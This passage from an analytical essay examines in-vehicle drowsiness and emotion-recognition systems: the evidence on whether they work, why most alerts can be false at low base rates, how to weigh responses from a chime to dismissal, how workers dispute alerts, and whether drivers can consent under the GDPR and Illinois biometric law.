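Drivers with an alarm might also set out tired because they trust it to wake them. The closest evidence comes from partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quotes a researcher who says the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety sees no safety benefit from partial automation, and that people using it are more likely to do other things at the wheel. Alarms may well tempt people less, since they do none of the driving. Many professional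 drivers already drive tired without an alarm. *NIOSH national survey of long-haul truck drivers* (Chen, Sieber and colleagues, 2015) reports that 24% of the 1,265 American drivers surveyed said they often kept driving despite fatigue, bad weather or heavy traffic. The question combines three different things, but an alarm would give little new information to a driver who already knows he is tired and keeps going.

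### Calming an angry driver

The usual proposals for angry or stressed drivers are a sympathetic voice assistant, calming music or softer cabin lighting. *The Effect of Road Rage Mood Changes on Driving Safety* is typical of the engineering work. It cites a system that recognised road rage from the voice with 93% accuracy and proposes ways for the car to respond, but does not test them. The emotional-support prototype by Liu and colleagues has been tested only for feasibility.

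A trial of any of these interventions would have to measure driving. Researchers could annoy people in a simulator, play music to a randomly chosen half, and compare speed, following distance and lane-keeping. Asking drivers whether they felt calmer would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether they drove more safely, because a driver can enjoy the music and still tailgate. The comparison group should also hear something, such as a traffic bulletin, since any voice might interrupt an angry train of thought. The trial should also include calm drivers whom the software wrongly labels as angry, because being told to calm down could well annoy them.

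The objection that talking to a voice assistant is itself distracting seems weaker than it sounds. Hands-free phone use was a factor in two of the 905 crashes Dingus studied. When he excluded tasks that also took the driver's eyes or hands away, the odds ratios for purely mental distraction were close to 1. Activities that took the driver's eyes off the road, such as using touchscreen menus, more than doubled the risk, so an assistant that expresses sympathy on a screen would be worse than one that only talks.

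### Wearables and bus drivers

The evidence from other workplaces resembles the evidence from cars. Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed 60 studies of wearable safety devices, from heart monitors and smart helmets to exoskeletons that support the back. They found good evidence that the devices can detect hazards such as poor posture and fatigue. But most of the studies were short or took place in controlled conditions, and there was limited evidence of a lasting fall in accidents.

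Researchers mostly measure how well a device classifies, or how hard a muscle works while the worker wears it. Few follow a site for years and count injuries, partly because serious injuries are rare. At a site with four a year, a fall to two could easily be chance. Mendes and colleagues also list ways that a device might make work more dangerous. For example, it might give so many alerts that workers pay less attention to their surroundings, or workers might rely on it too much to notice hazards for them.

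The US Government Accountability Office's *Wearable Technologies* (2024) reached a similar view of exoskeletons and posture sensors in factories and warehouses. It found limited evidence that they reduce injuries, and noted that the success stories for posture sensors came from their manufacturers. Neither review is about emotion, but posture is much easier to detect. If researchers haven't yet shown that posture warnings prevent injuries, there is little reason to assume that emotion warnings do. TechNode's *The rise of emotion AI* (2026) describes a firm that already offers emotion screening to high-risk industries, and lists measuring whether the interventions work among the firm's remaining challenges.

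Australia's heavy vehicle regulator commissioned interviews with nearly 80 people at 12 freight and bus companies and found almost unanimous belief in fatigue cameras (NHVR, 2020). The companies had applied to take part, so sceptics may have stayed away. Drivers who believe in a system are more likely to act on its warnings, but their belief isn't evidence that the cameras prevent accidents.

The best-known attempt to monitor the emotions of transport workers took place in Beijing in 2022, when the city's main bus operator issued 1,800 wristbands, mainly to drivers on highways and long routes between provinces. According to China Daily's *Monitoring systems to ensure bus drivers' health on the road*, the bands measure things like heart rate, blood pressure and sleep, as well as "depression, anxiety and other emotional states", and can send the data to a command centre. The Independent's *China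 forces bus drivers to wear emotion-tracking bracelets* (2022) reported that legal experts had privacy concerns.

China Daily gives no accident figures and describes no comparison between drivers with and without the wristbands. Such a comparison would have been difficult because the operator was also fitting thousands of buses with collision-warning systems and cameras that detect abnormal driver behaviour, and had put more than 40,000 drivers through psychological tests. If accidents fell, the wristbands would be only one of several possible reasons, and the least plausible. A sensor that reliably detected a racing heart could still help a driver who was falling ill at the wheel, but that medical use doesn't require the band to identify an emotion.

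### Sleep, schedules and places to stop

Sleep can reverse the impairment caused by drowsiness and a warning sound cannot, so alarms should be compared with sleep as well as with doing nothing. Macek cites a study in which people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours performed as badly as, or worse than, people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries.

Measures that give people more sleep or somewhere to rest don't require anyone to detect drowsiness, and their effects have been studied by counting crashes. In South Korea, small extra rest areas between the main ones on freeways reduced drowsy-driving crashes by 14%, according to another study that Macek cites. In Fairfax County, Virginia, teenagers had significantly higher crash rates than other teenagers in the state before their high schools moved to a later start. These studies have weaknesses too,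 since officials may put rest areas where crashes have recently been frequent, and police are poor at recognising drowsy crashes.

Employers can reduce tired driving in ways that a car can't, such as shortening shifts, hiring enough people to cover absences, allowing naps and not penalising late deliveries. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) notes that a driver who gets real-time feedback on her alertness can choose to take a break, but this helps little if her schedule has no room for one. An alertness test at the depot could also keep a tired driver off the road, whereas an alarm in the vehicle goes off when she is already driving.

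The Australian fleet combined alarms with better rostering, using the camera data to counsel individual drivers and to adjust crews and rosters. Some of the 94% fall in long eye closures may therefore be due to the roster changes. The company could have improved the rosters without cameras, though less precisely, by asking drivers when they were tired.

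## When a reading is accurate enough to act on

The Australian freight company that cut long eye closures by 94% used the same cameras to sound alarms, alert dispatchers and adjust rosters. A false alarm is a brief nuisance, but a false reading that reaches the person who writes the rosters could lose a driver work. So whether a detector is accurate enough depends on how people use its alerts. It also depends on how often the state it detects occurs, because even a good detector gives mostly false alerts when that state is rare.

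### Why most alerts can be false

In this invented example, a detector checks 100,000 moments of driving. It catches 80% of true cases (its sensitivity) and gives a false alert in 5% of all other moments (a specificity of 95%).

| | State present 0.2% of the time | State present 1.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Moments with the state | 200 | 1,600 |
| True alerts | 160 | 1,280 |
| False alerts | 4,990 | 4,920 |
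| Precision | 3% | 21% |

The detector is the same in both columns. The number of false alerts hardly changes, because the state is absent nearly all the time in either case, but there are eight times as many true cases to find. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $p$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The 1.6% rate is close to the estimate for visibly drowsy driving in the large American naturalistic study, and strong emotion was even rarer. Using the eyelid-based estimate of 6% instead would raise the precision to 51%. So a vendor's precision figure means little unless the vendor also defines drowsiness.

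Results from a real fleet were close to the right-hand column. For *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 25,000 six-second clips from a logistics company's freight vehicles, each saved because the on-board system had raised an alarm. The researchers labelled 2,065 of the roughly 2,500 test clips as showing no fatigue, which suggests that only about 17% of the alarms were correct. The true figure could be higher, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the clips, and six seconds may be too short to recognise some sleepy drivers.

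A drowsiness detector's alerts can be much less reliable on the road than in a test. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports 92% accuracy, a 6% false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 3%, from a test of ten people typing in front of a webcam. If they were drowsy in half of the test moments, about 94% of the system's alerts would be correct. On a road where drivers were drowsy 1.6% of the time, the same error rates would make only about 21% of alerts correct.

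The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system makes a judgement. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a system that judges once a minute gives three false alarms an hour, and one that judges once a second gives 180. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which predicts when drivers will take back control from driver assistance, reports two false-alarm rates for the same setting, 5.3% of short intervals and 10.0% of longer windows. Neither is a rate per hour of driving.

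Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that most collision warnings would be false even from a sensitive system, because collisions are so rare. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, similarly warns that drunk-driving detection with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of wrong decisions a year. The regulator's own figures imply a higher number. Americans make about 227 billion trips a year, and the report cites an estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, a system with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would stop about 127 million trips by drunk drivers and 227 million by sober ones.

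### Weighing a mistake against a benefit

A low precision doesn't always make an alert useless. Let $p$ now be the probability that the driver really is drowsy, given the alert. Acting brings a benefit $B$ if she is drowsy and a cost $C$ if she isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Only the ratio of $B$ to $C$ matters, so the units can be arbitrary. Suppose $B$ is 50 for warning a drowsy driver and $C$ is 1 for a needless chime. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the chime is worth sounding even when 97% of alerts are false. Now suppose the company instead takes the driver off her shift, and $C$ is 100 for doing so wrongly. If $B$ stays at 50, the threshold rises to 100/150, or about 67%, and both columns of the table fall far below it. To reach 67% at a base rate of 1.6%, the detector would have to give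 640 false alerts instead of 4,920 while still catching as many drowsy drivers.

The benefit depends on whether drivers respond to the chime. If half ignore it, $B$ falls to 25 and the threshold rises to about 4%. The chime would then no longer be worth sounding for a state present only 0.2% of the time, because its precision there is 3%.

Designers rarely discuss $B$ and $C$, but every alarm setting implies a ratio between them. *Embedded System Performance Analysis for Implementing a Portable Drowsiness Detection System* (2022) describes a system whose designers chose the setting that minimised twice the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. Counting a miss as only twice as bad as a false alarm implies a threshold of one in three, which seems too high for a buzzer that might prevent a death.

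### Costs that the rule misses

The rule treats each false chime as a separate small harm, which ignores alarm fatigue. Three false chimes an hour add up to 30 in a ten-hour day. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research showing that a person with a warning system may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Some drivers go further than ignoring the warnings and cover the camera, which also blocks its useful warnings. In Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), a delivery driver in Kentucky said that most drivers at his company covered their cameras with stickers.

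The rule also uses an average over all drivers, although errors often recur for the same people, as they did for glasses wearers in the ALFIE audit. If the 100,000 moments come from 100 drivers with 1,000 moments each, specificity is 95% whether the 4,990 false alerts are spread evenly, at about 50 per driver, or all come from five drivers whom the system misjudges every time they are awake.

This makes repeated alerts easy to misread. Each alert from the example detector multiplies the odds that the driver is drowsy by 80/5, or 16. At a base rate of 1.6%, one alert raises the probability to 21%. If the errors were independent, a second would raise it to 81%, well over the threshold for taking someone off a shift. But if the system gives false alerts because of the shape of a driver's eyes, later alerts add no evidence that the driver is drowsy.

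Finally, other road users and the employer gain when a drowsy driver stops, but a driver whom the company wrongly sends home may lose a day's pay. If the employer bears only 10 of the 100 units of cost from wrongly sending a driver home, its own threshold falls from 67% to 17%. It would then gain by acting on alerts with 21% precision, and would send home about four drivers who were not drowsy for every one who was. Paying drivers for the shifts they lose would correct much of this. It would also let a company be cautious for the sake of other road users without reducing the driver's pay.

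### From a chime to dismissal

Responses to an alert can vary widely in severity. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Catching Driver Fatigue is One Thing* (2026), an article sponsored by the camera vendor Lytx, argues that few fleets have worked out what should follow a detection. The differences between responses would matter to a night driver with ptosis, a drooping upper eyelid, whose camera flagged him as drowsy on every shift although he was wide awake.

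| Response | What happens to this driver | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | He hears useless chimes and may ignore a true one | An alert, from a system adjusted to his eyes |
| Suggest a break | He loses time, unless he can decline | An alert and his own judgement |
| Tell a supervisor | He gains a reputation for driving tired | A check of the clip and a talk with him |
| Slow the vehicle | He and the traffic behind him face a new hazard | Several strong signs, such as long eye closure and no response to warnings |
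| Discipline him or cut his pay | He pays for a medical condition | Evidence of misconduct, independent of the camera |
| Dismiss him | He loses his living | All of this, a medical assessment and an appeal |

Suggesting a break is a mild response only if the driver can refuse. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, repeats an account that one driver gave to CNBC. In that account, if a camera detects a yawn, the driver is told to pull over for at least 15 minutes, and a driver who carries on may get a call from the boss. A yawn is weak evidence of sleepiness, and a refusal to stop adds little to it, because the driver may know that he isn't tired.

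Unlike most responses to a reading, slowing or stopping the vehicle leaves no time for anyone to check the reading first. NHTSA thinks that preventing a drunk driver's car from setting off would probably work, but warns that stopping it in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. The right response also depends on the driver's state, because a drowsy driver needs sleep, a distracted one needs to look up, and a drunk one should not be driving at all. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed telling these states apart among the unsolved technical problems.

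Discipline can wait, so there is no good reason to base it on an unchecked alert. Its safety benefit is probably smaller too, since punishing a driver days later does nothing about the drowsiness that set off the alert. If $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 100, the threshold is 91%. For dismissal, a benefit of 50 and a harm of 1,000 from a mistake would give a threshold of 95%. These numbers are also invented, but no plausible ones would justify dismissing someone on alerts that are right a fifth of the time. Even a correct reading shows only that a driver was sleepy, which may be the fault of whoever set his hours. Punishing him for it would give other drivers a reason to hide their tiredness.

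Linking pay to camera alerts is already common at Amazon's delivery contractors. Vice reported in 2021 that Amazon gave these small companies a weekly score, on which their bonuses depended. A company needed fewer than five distraction events per 100 routes for a top score, so one false event every 20 routes would be enough to miss it, even if every driver was fully attentive.

### What a reviewer can see

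The usual remedy is to have a person check each alert before it has serious consequences. The Australian fleet did this sensibly. Every detection set off the alarm at once, including those staff later rejected as false, but dispatchers heard only about the confirmed ones.

A reviewer watching such a clip can see whether the driver's eyes were shut and for how long, whether his head dropped, whether he was looking down at his lap, and whether glare had interfered with the software. If two reviewers disagree, they can replay the clip and count the frames. A reviewer can't see how sleepy the driver felt, and a drooping eyelid might mislead her too, but she could compare the clip with one from the start of his shift.

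Such a check can greatly increase precision. Suppose that the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts in the example and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. At a base rate of 1.6%, that leaves 1,152 true alerts and 492 false ones, a precision of 70%, which is just enough to justify taking a driver off a shift. At 0.2%, it leaves 144 true alerts and 499 false ones, a precision of 22%. These gains require the reviewer's mistakes to be largely independent of the software's.

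That condition is hard to meet with a score for anger. A supervisor who replays a call can check whether the agent raised his voice or swore, or whether the software scored the customer's voice by mistake, but she can't check whether he was angry, because she too can only infer that from his voice. If she has already seen a high score, she will probably listen for anger. Hiding the score and mixing in unflagged calls would help. It would be simpler to ask whether the agent was rude, which a reviewer can judge from what he said without an emotion score.

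Some evidence suggests that people accept such scores too easily. In the office study by Kaur and colleagues, workers accepted most of the software's readings of their own emotions, even though the readings often contradicted their diaries. The study didn't test supervisors, but they know less about an employee's feelings than the employee does and so have less reason to object.

Careful review is harder when there are many alerts. At a base rate of 1.6%, the example detector raises 6,200 alerts per 100,000 moments. If each moment is a minute and each review takes a minute, a company needs one full-time reviewer for every 16 drivers on the road. Most of the alerts will be false, so the reviewer may stop looking closely.

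Vendors are selling ways to reduce this work. *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI* (Roberto, 2026) describes in-cab warnings designed to reduce the number of videos managers review. *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response* (Lockridge, 2026) reports on software that automates a fleet's response to camera data. A second model can be a useful filter. Gao and colleagues' model wrongly flagged only 7% of the clips without fatigue (about 145 of 2,065) and correctly identified 72% of the 218 most dangerous cases. At least half of its flags were therefore right, compared with about a sixth of the original alarms. But a second model that uses the same video may make the same mistakes about the same faces, so it is a poor substitute for a person when a job is at stake.

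### Disputing an alert

Drivers who want to dispute an alert need to see the images that triggered it. One Amazon delivery driver told Vice that Amazon doesn't reply when his company emails to ask for the images behind his score. Other drivers said that the cameras flagged them for checking their mirrors, or for following too closely when another car had cut in. The owner of a delivery company in Washington state said that appealing was futile because there were so many alerts and appeals were so unlikely to succeed.

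Amazon said its staff manually review every event a company appeals, and that accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras. The cameras could have reduced accidents overall and still misjudged particular drivers. Vice spoke to only a handful of people, who may have had more trouble than most, so the interviews can't establish how often the cameras were wrong. But they do show how a right of appeal can fail. Amazon's portal was for delivery companies, and a driver in Oklahoma said his managers wouldn't take up a complaint unless he already had clear evidence.

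Many of these disputes would be easy to settle with video. The Oklahoma driver said that cameras had reported stop sign violations on country roads that had no stop sign, and anyone with the video could check this. A driver told Fortune (2023) that a camera had mistaken a colleague scratching his beard for a man on the phone, and that he had disputed the violation. An agent whom software labels as angry has no comparable footage and can only say that he wasn't angry.

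Research on other platform workers suggests what a better process would need. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on ride-hailing drivers locked out of their accounts, reports that companies often withhold even basic anonymised details of the trip behind a passenger's complaint and often ignore detailed appeals. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food couriers, recommends that platforms reconstruct disputed events from their own logs so that workers don't spend unpaid time explaining themselves. It also recommends that workers be able to challenge the reconstruction.

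Without a workable appeal, people change their behaviour to suit the camera. Several drivers told Vice that they now stopped twice at junctions, once for the camera and once where they could see the traffic. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites a study in which London bus drivers changed how they drove to avoid being flagged. Some of these changes may be safer, but a driver who stops checking his mirrors to protect his score is more dangerous than before.

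Winning an appeal against one alert would do little for the driver with the drooping eyelid, because the system would trigger another alert the next night. The company would have to recalibrate the system to his eyes or switch it off for him. It would also have to delete the earlier alerts so that no manager later mistook them for a history of driving tired.

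## Whether drivers and workers can consent

Many of the Amazon delivery drivers who put stickers over their cameras had presumably signed a form agreeing to be filmed. Such a signature counts as consent only if the person knows what the system will infer about her, can refuse without losing anything, and can change her mind later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation 2016/679) sets much the same conditions, requiring consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

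### Four people in front of a camera

| | Can they know what the system infers? | Can they refuse without loss? | Can they withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed lorry driver | If the employer explains it | Only if it costs no shifts, pay or goodwill | In theory, with the same risks |
| Delivery contractor | If the client explains it | Rarely, because refusing may end the work | Usually only by leaving |
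| Owner of a new car | From the manual and terms | Not the compulsory camera, but possibly extra features | She can silence the warnings until the next start |
| That car's passenger | Rarely | Only by not getting in | Not for anything already recorded |

A lorry driver's employer controls his shifts, so the driver has to guess whether he would be punished for refusing emotion monitoring. The employer may never have punished anyone for refusing, but the driver can't be sure of that when he decides.

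The contractor may work for a small firm that delivers for one large client, and the client writes the camera rules. Her boss might be unable to change them even if he or she agreed with every objection. The contractor could look for other work, but EDPB guidance doesn't let a company defend a forced choice by pointing to what another company offers. That guidance is about services such as websites, but the reasoning applies here too, because her freedom to choose would otherwise depend on how many rival firms used cameras.

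Nobody asks the car owner to consent to the compulsory camera, because the law requires the carmaker to fit it. Consent matters if the carmaker adds something optional, such as a voice assistant that guesses the owner's mood. The owner can refuse freely as long as the rest of the car works as well without the assistant. The EDPB gives the example of a lifestyle app that asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. If the app works less well after the user withdraws permission, the permission was never valid.

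A passenger probably doesn't know that the car has a feature that senses mood, and never sees the terms the owner accepted. A cabin microphone picks up the passenger's voice along with the owner's. The carmaker could avoid much of this problem by switching the feature off when someone is in another seat, since cars already detect passengers for seat-belt reminders.

Even a willing driver may not be told enough to decide. The EDPB's minimum list for informed consent includes who is collecting the data, what kind of data they collect, why they collect it, and the right to withdraw. An employer could cover the whole list without mentioning error rates, but a driver would surely want to know if most alerts were likely to be false, which can happen even with a good detector.

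### Why European law rarely accepts an employee's consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. Under Article 7(4), consent is doubtful if someone had to give it to get a contract that doesn't need the data. Under Recital 43, part of the law's explanatory preamble, consent is not a valid basis where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. The recital mentions public authorities in particular, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to employers. It thinks employees are unlikely to respond freely to, for example, a request to switch on camera monitoring.

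The EDPB allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew comes to an office, and staff who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. For a lorry driver, this would mean a lorry without the camera, on the same routes and for the same pay.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took a similar view in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), which also covers freelancers in an employment relationship. It warned that a worker leaving a device's default settings unchanged does not count as consent.

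Employers therefore mostly rely on other legal bases. They can process data needed for the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages, or data the law requires them to collect, such as tax records. For most monitoring they have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the monitoring has a proper purpose, is necessary and proportionate, and uses the least intrusive method. The Working Party suggested limits such as sampling instead of continuous recording, and preferred preventing a problem to detecting it. For instance, an employer that can block forbidden websites shouldn't log everyone's browsing. By that logic, an alarm that wakes the driver and stores nothing is much easier to justify than one that also keeps a record of the driver.

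The Working Party treats data from wristbands and other wearables that track workers' health and activity as health data, which an employer can't process without a special exception. Explicit consent is one exception, but employees can't give it any more freely than ordinary consent. The employer would therefore need another, such as a national employment law that authorises the processing and includes safeguards.

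These rules protect workers from meaningless consent forms, but they also let an employer relying on legitimate interests proceed without asking anyone for permission. The worker can object, and a regulator can demand the employer's reasoning. If neither happens, only the employer has assessed whether its interests justify the monitoring. Sum and colleagues note that gaps in the GDPR still let organisations surveil workers while complying with it.

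### What workers said about an optional app

*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) is based on six online sessions of about 90 minutes each, with 15 participants in total. They came from 10 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, and included managers, software developers, legal specialists and a union organiser. One session became an interview with a single person after late rescheduling.

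Each group discussed Amellio, an invented app that would collect data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tell workers about their wellbeing. Using it was optional, though managers encouraged it. The participants judged it by the FRIES standard, which Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, developed for sexual consent. Under this standard, consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

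Several participants thought that even an optional app would put pressure on them. The researchers had suggested that a worker could raise concerns in a meeting with her manager and one of the app's developers. One participant compared going to it with "outing yourself as someone with concerns", and pointed out that the employer might be able to see who had clicked on the app even if the readings stayed encrypted. Another worried that the app would reveal that he was autistic, which he didn't want to discuss with his manager. But one software developer thought a request would be coercive only if the company singled someone out instead of asking all employees.

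Enthusiasm was the hardest part of the standard to apply. Some people said they often trade their data for a useful product without being enthusiastic. At work, a manager's encouragement makes it hard to tell enthusiasm from obedience. Participants wanted to agree to some uses and refuse others, but those who built such systems doubted that this was always practical. For example, a sleep tracker can't report on someone's sleep without her sleep data.

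The participants wanted companies to make the system opt-in, with no penalty for staying out, to keep managers from knowing who had joined, and to give people time to think. They also asked for evidence that the app worked, regular prompts to reconsider, and an outside body to hold the company to its promises. One participant, however, expected people to click anything to get rid of frequent prompts, as they do with cookie banners. The same person suggested avoiding the problem by giving each worker $500 to spend on health and not asking what they bought.

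Most participants worked in technology, all were white or Asian, and they were imagining an app rather than using one. Chowdhary and colleagues accept that other workers may see things differently. An easily replaced warehouse worker would probably find it harder to refuse than a software developer, so the study may well understate the pressure to consent.

### Amazon's form and the Illinois lawsuits

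In March 2021, drivers delivering for Amazon in the United States had to sign a biometric consent form or lose their jobs, according to Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021). The EFF, a digital rights group, put the number of drivers affected at about 75,000. Common Dreams, a news site, quoted the form as allowing a camera that "collects your photograph for the purposes of confirming your identity". Amazon's camera policy also covered alerts about behaviour such as distracted driving. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon mandating drivers sign ‘biometric consent’ form or lose jobs* mentions a driver who quit over the cameras and another who refused to sign.

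Amazon defended the cameras on safety grounds. It told HotHardware (*Amazon Forces Delivery Drivers To Agree To Constant Biometric Surveillance*, 2021) that in a pilot covering two million miles, accidents fell by 48%, distracted driving by 45%, stop-sign violations by 20% and driving without a seat belt by 60%. If Amazon's figures are right, they are a good argument for making the cameras compulsory, but then the form is a notice, and calling it consent is misleading.

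The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) requires a private company, before collecting biometric data, to tell people in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and to get a written release. Employees can be required to sign the release "as a condition of employment", which would normally make the consent invalid in Europe. It is less clear whether the Illinois wording covers a form required by Amazon, since Amazon's contractors employ the drivers.

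BIPA has still cost camera companies millions of dollars, because people can sue without waiting for a regulator. A company owes at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2021 Joshua Lewis, a lorry driver, sued his employer, Maverick Transportation, and the camera vendor Lytx, alleging that the system scanned the geometry of his face. Lytx replied that its software detects driving behaviour and doesn't collect biometric data. The court refused to dismiss the case. The drivers' lawyers interpreted this to mean that the law covers face scans even if nobody uses them for identification.

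The case ended without a trial when a federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement in July 2025. FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* reported payments of about $631 each to 2,061 Illinois residents and $845 each to 1,538 other drivers. The recipients were about 4% of the estimated 85,000 people who might have been eligible. Maverick had already paid $56,800 for 71 drivers, according to Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025).

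Other cases have also ended in settlements or are unresolved:

- **Samsara**, another camera vendor, agreed to pay $3.95 million. The court gave preliminary approval in June 2025 and set a final hearing for that October, according to *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* (2025).
- **Lily Transportation** agreed to pay $132,300 to drivers whom Samsara cameras had recorded without their written consent. Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement* estimates $463 each.
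- **Ryder** reached an agreement with two drivers in September 2025 after failing to get the case dismissed. Other drivers could still bring the class claims again, as Bloomberg Government's *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit* (2025) explains.

Future payments will probably be smaller. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that a person can recover damages only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases on 1 April 2026. A driver whose face a camera had unlawfully scanned on 250 shifts might once have sought $250,000 for negligence, but could now normally expect $1,000 at most.

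None of these settlements resolved whether a driver had agreed freely. A company can mostly comply with BIPA by doing the paperwork, so one that loses such a case can prepare for the next by improving its form. The act's list of biometric identifiers covers eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face. It doesn't include heart rate or sweat, so a company could apparently give out stress wristbands in Illinois without getting a release.

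### A wristband in three steps

Suppose a bus company offers its drivers a free wristband that estimates stress, with readings only the driver can see. A year later, the company starts paying £40 a month to anyone who wears one, and the year after that it begins publishing each depot's participation rate, using the same consent form throughout.

At the start, a driver can refuse to wear a wristband with little or no penalty, provided that managers can't find out who took one. To give properly informed consent, though, she should know that a watch's stress score barely tracked how stressed people felt in the large Dutch student study.

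The bonus can pressure drivers to consent even though nobody's pay goes down. The EDPB doesn't rule out all incentives, and it sees no harm when a shopper who withdraws consent only stops getting personalised discounts. But its test for employees is stricter, and a driver who refuses the wristband earns £480 a year less than a colleague who wears one. A driver with savings may not mind, but one who is behind on her rent can hardly afford to refuse. Withdrawing is even harder once she relies on the money. The bonus also requires payroll to keep a list of who wears the wristband, so managers can now find out who doesn't.

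The depot figures don't include names, but in a depot of 20 drivers with 95% participation, only one person has refused, and colleagues will soon work out who. If the company praises depots with high rates, that driver's refusal also lets her colleagues down. In a depot of 400 with 60% participation, the figure reveals almost nothing about any one driver.

Drivers who refuse the wristband therefore give up the £40 bonus, even if many wouldn't feel pressured until the figures came out. The company could fix this by paying everyone the £40 and leaving the wristband optional. If hardly anyone then wore it, the company would learn that most drivers didn't want it.

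### When consent may be the wrong test

Workers accept many compulsory safety measures, and few people think a lorry driver should be able to opt out of a seat belt. But a seat belt doesn't usually produce a judgement about the person wearing it, so an alcohol test, which is intrusive and can end a career, is a closer comparison to emotion recognition. Most people accept alcohol tests because alcohol clearly impairs driving, the test is fairly accurate, and a driver can ask for a second one. These are good reasons to make drowsiness alarms compulsory too, as long as the alarms work. They are much weaker reasons for compulsory emotion scoring, because there is no equivalent second test for anger.

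A cyclist beside a 40-tonne lorry has at least as much to lose as the driver if he falls asleep, and nobody asks for her consent either. If every driver could refuse the camera, the most tired might be the most eager to do so. The cyclist's safety may even justify telling the company about a drowsy episode, since long eye closures in the Australian fleet fell most when dispatchers were told about them too. But it doesn't justify using a clip of the episode to cut the driver's pay, or scoring the mood of an office worker who isn't endangering anyone.

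Some workers want the data. A driver might like to know whether night shifts are harder on her than day shifts. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study would welcome a tool that helped them grow in their job rather than one that helped managers manage. Sum and colleagues describe earlier research on ride-hailing drivers who tracked their own work to find discrepancies in their pay. It would be a pity if a rule meant to protect workers kept useful devices from them. An employer can avoid this by paying for the device without having access to the readings, and there would then be little reason to doubt the worker's consent.

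Monitoring people against their will also has practical drawbacks. Sum and colleagues analysed 200 Reddit posts about surveillance at work and interviewed 10 employees and managers. They found that workers with little power to openly refuse monitoring complained to one another, used technical workarounds, deliberately slowed down or quit. An employer that overrides its workers' objections may therefore get worse data and anger its staff.

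### Agreeing as a group

A union or works council (a body of elected employee representatives found in many European workplaces) can refuse on everyone's behalf, so no single worker has to come forward with concerns. Either can also hire an expert to examine a vendor's test results, which few drivers could do alone. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set specific rules for employees' data through laws or collective agreements, provided that the rules protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. The Article 29 Working Party noted that some countries legally require employers to get their works council's approval for policies on monitoring computer and phone use. It wanted a representative sample of employees to help assess such monitoring everywhere, partly because IT staff often write the policies and tend to think mainly about security.

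Collective consent can go wrong, as a 2023 Illinois case against Roosevelt University shows. The state's supreme court ruled that a union-represented worker couldn't pursue his claim under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because deciding whether his union had consented for him would mean interpreting its contract with the employer, which federal labour law governs. The employer relied on a clause that gave it the "exclusive right to direct the employees". According to the law firm Paul Hastings, an earlier federal ruling left an arbitrator to decide whether the union had bargained over the issue or consented. Workers could therefore lose their right to sue because their union accepted a general clause without thinking about cameras. Justia's *Illinois High Court Holds State Privacy Act Claims Are Preempted* (2023) criticises the reasoning as in tension with US Supreme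 Court precedent, and points out that unions usually can't waive rights that a state law gives to individual employees.

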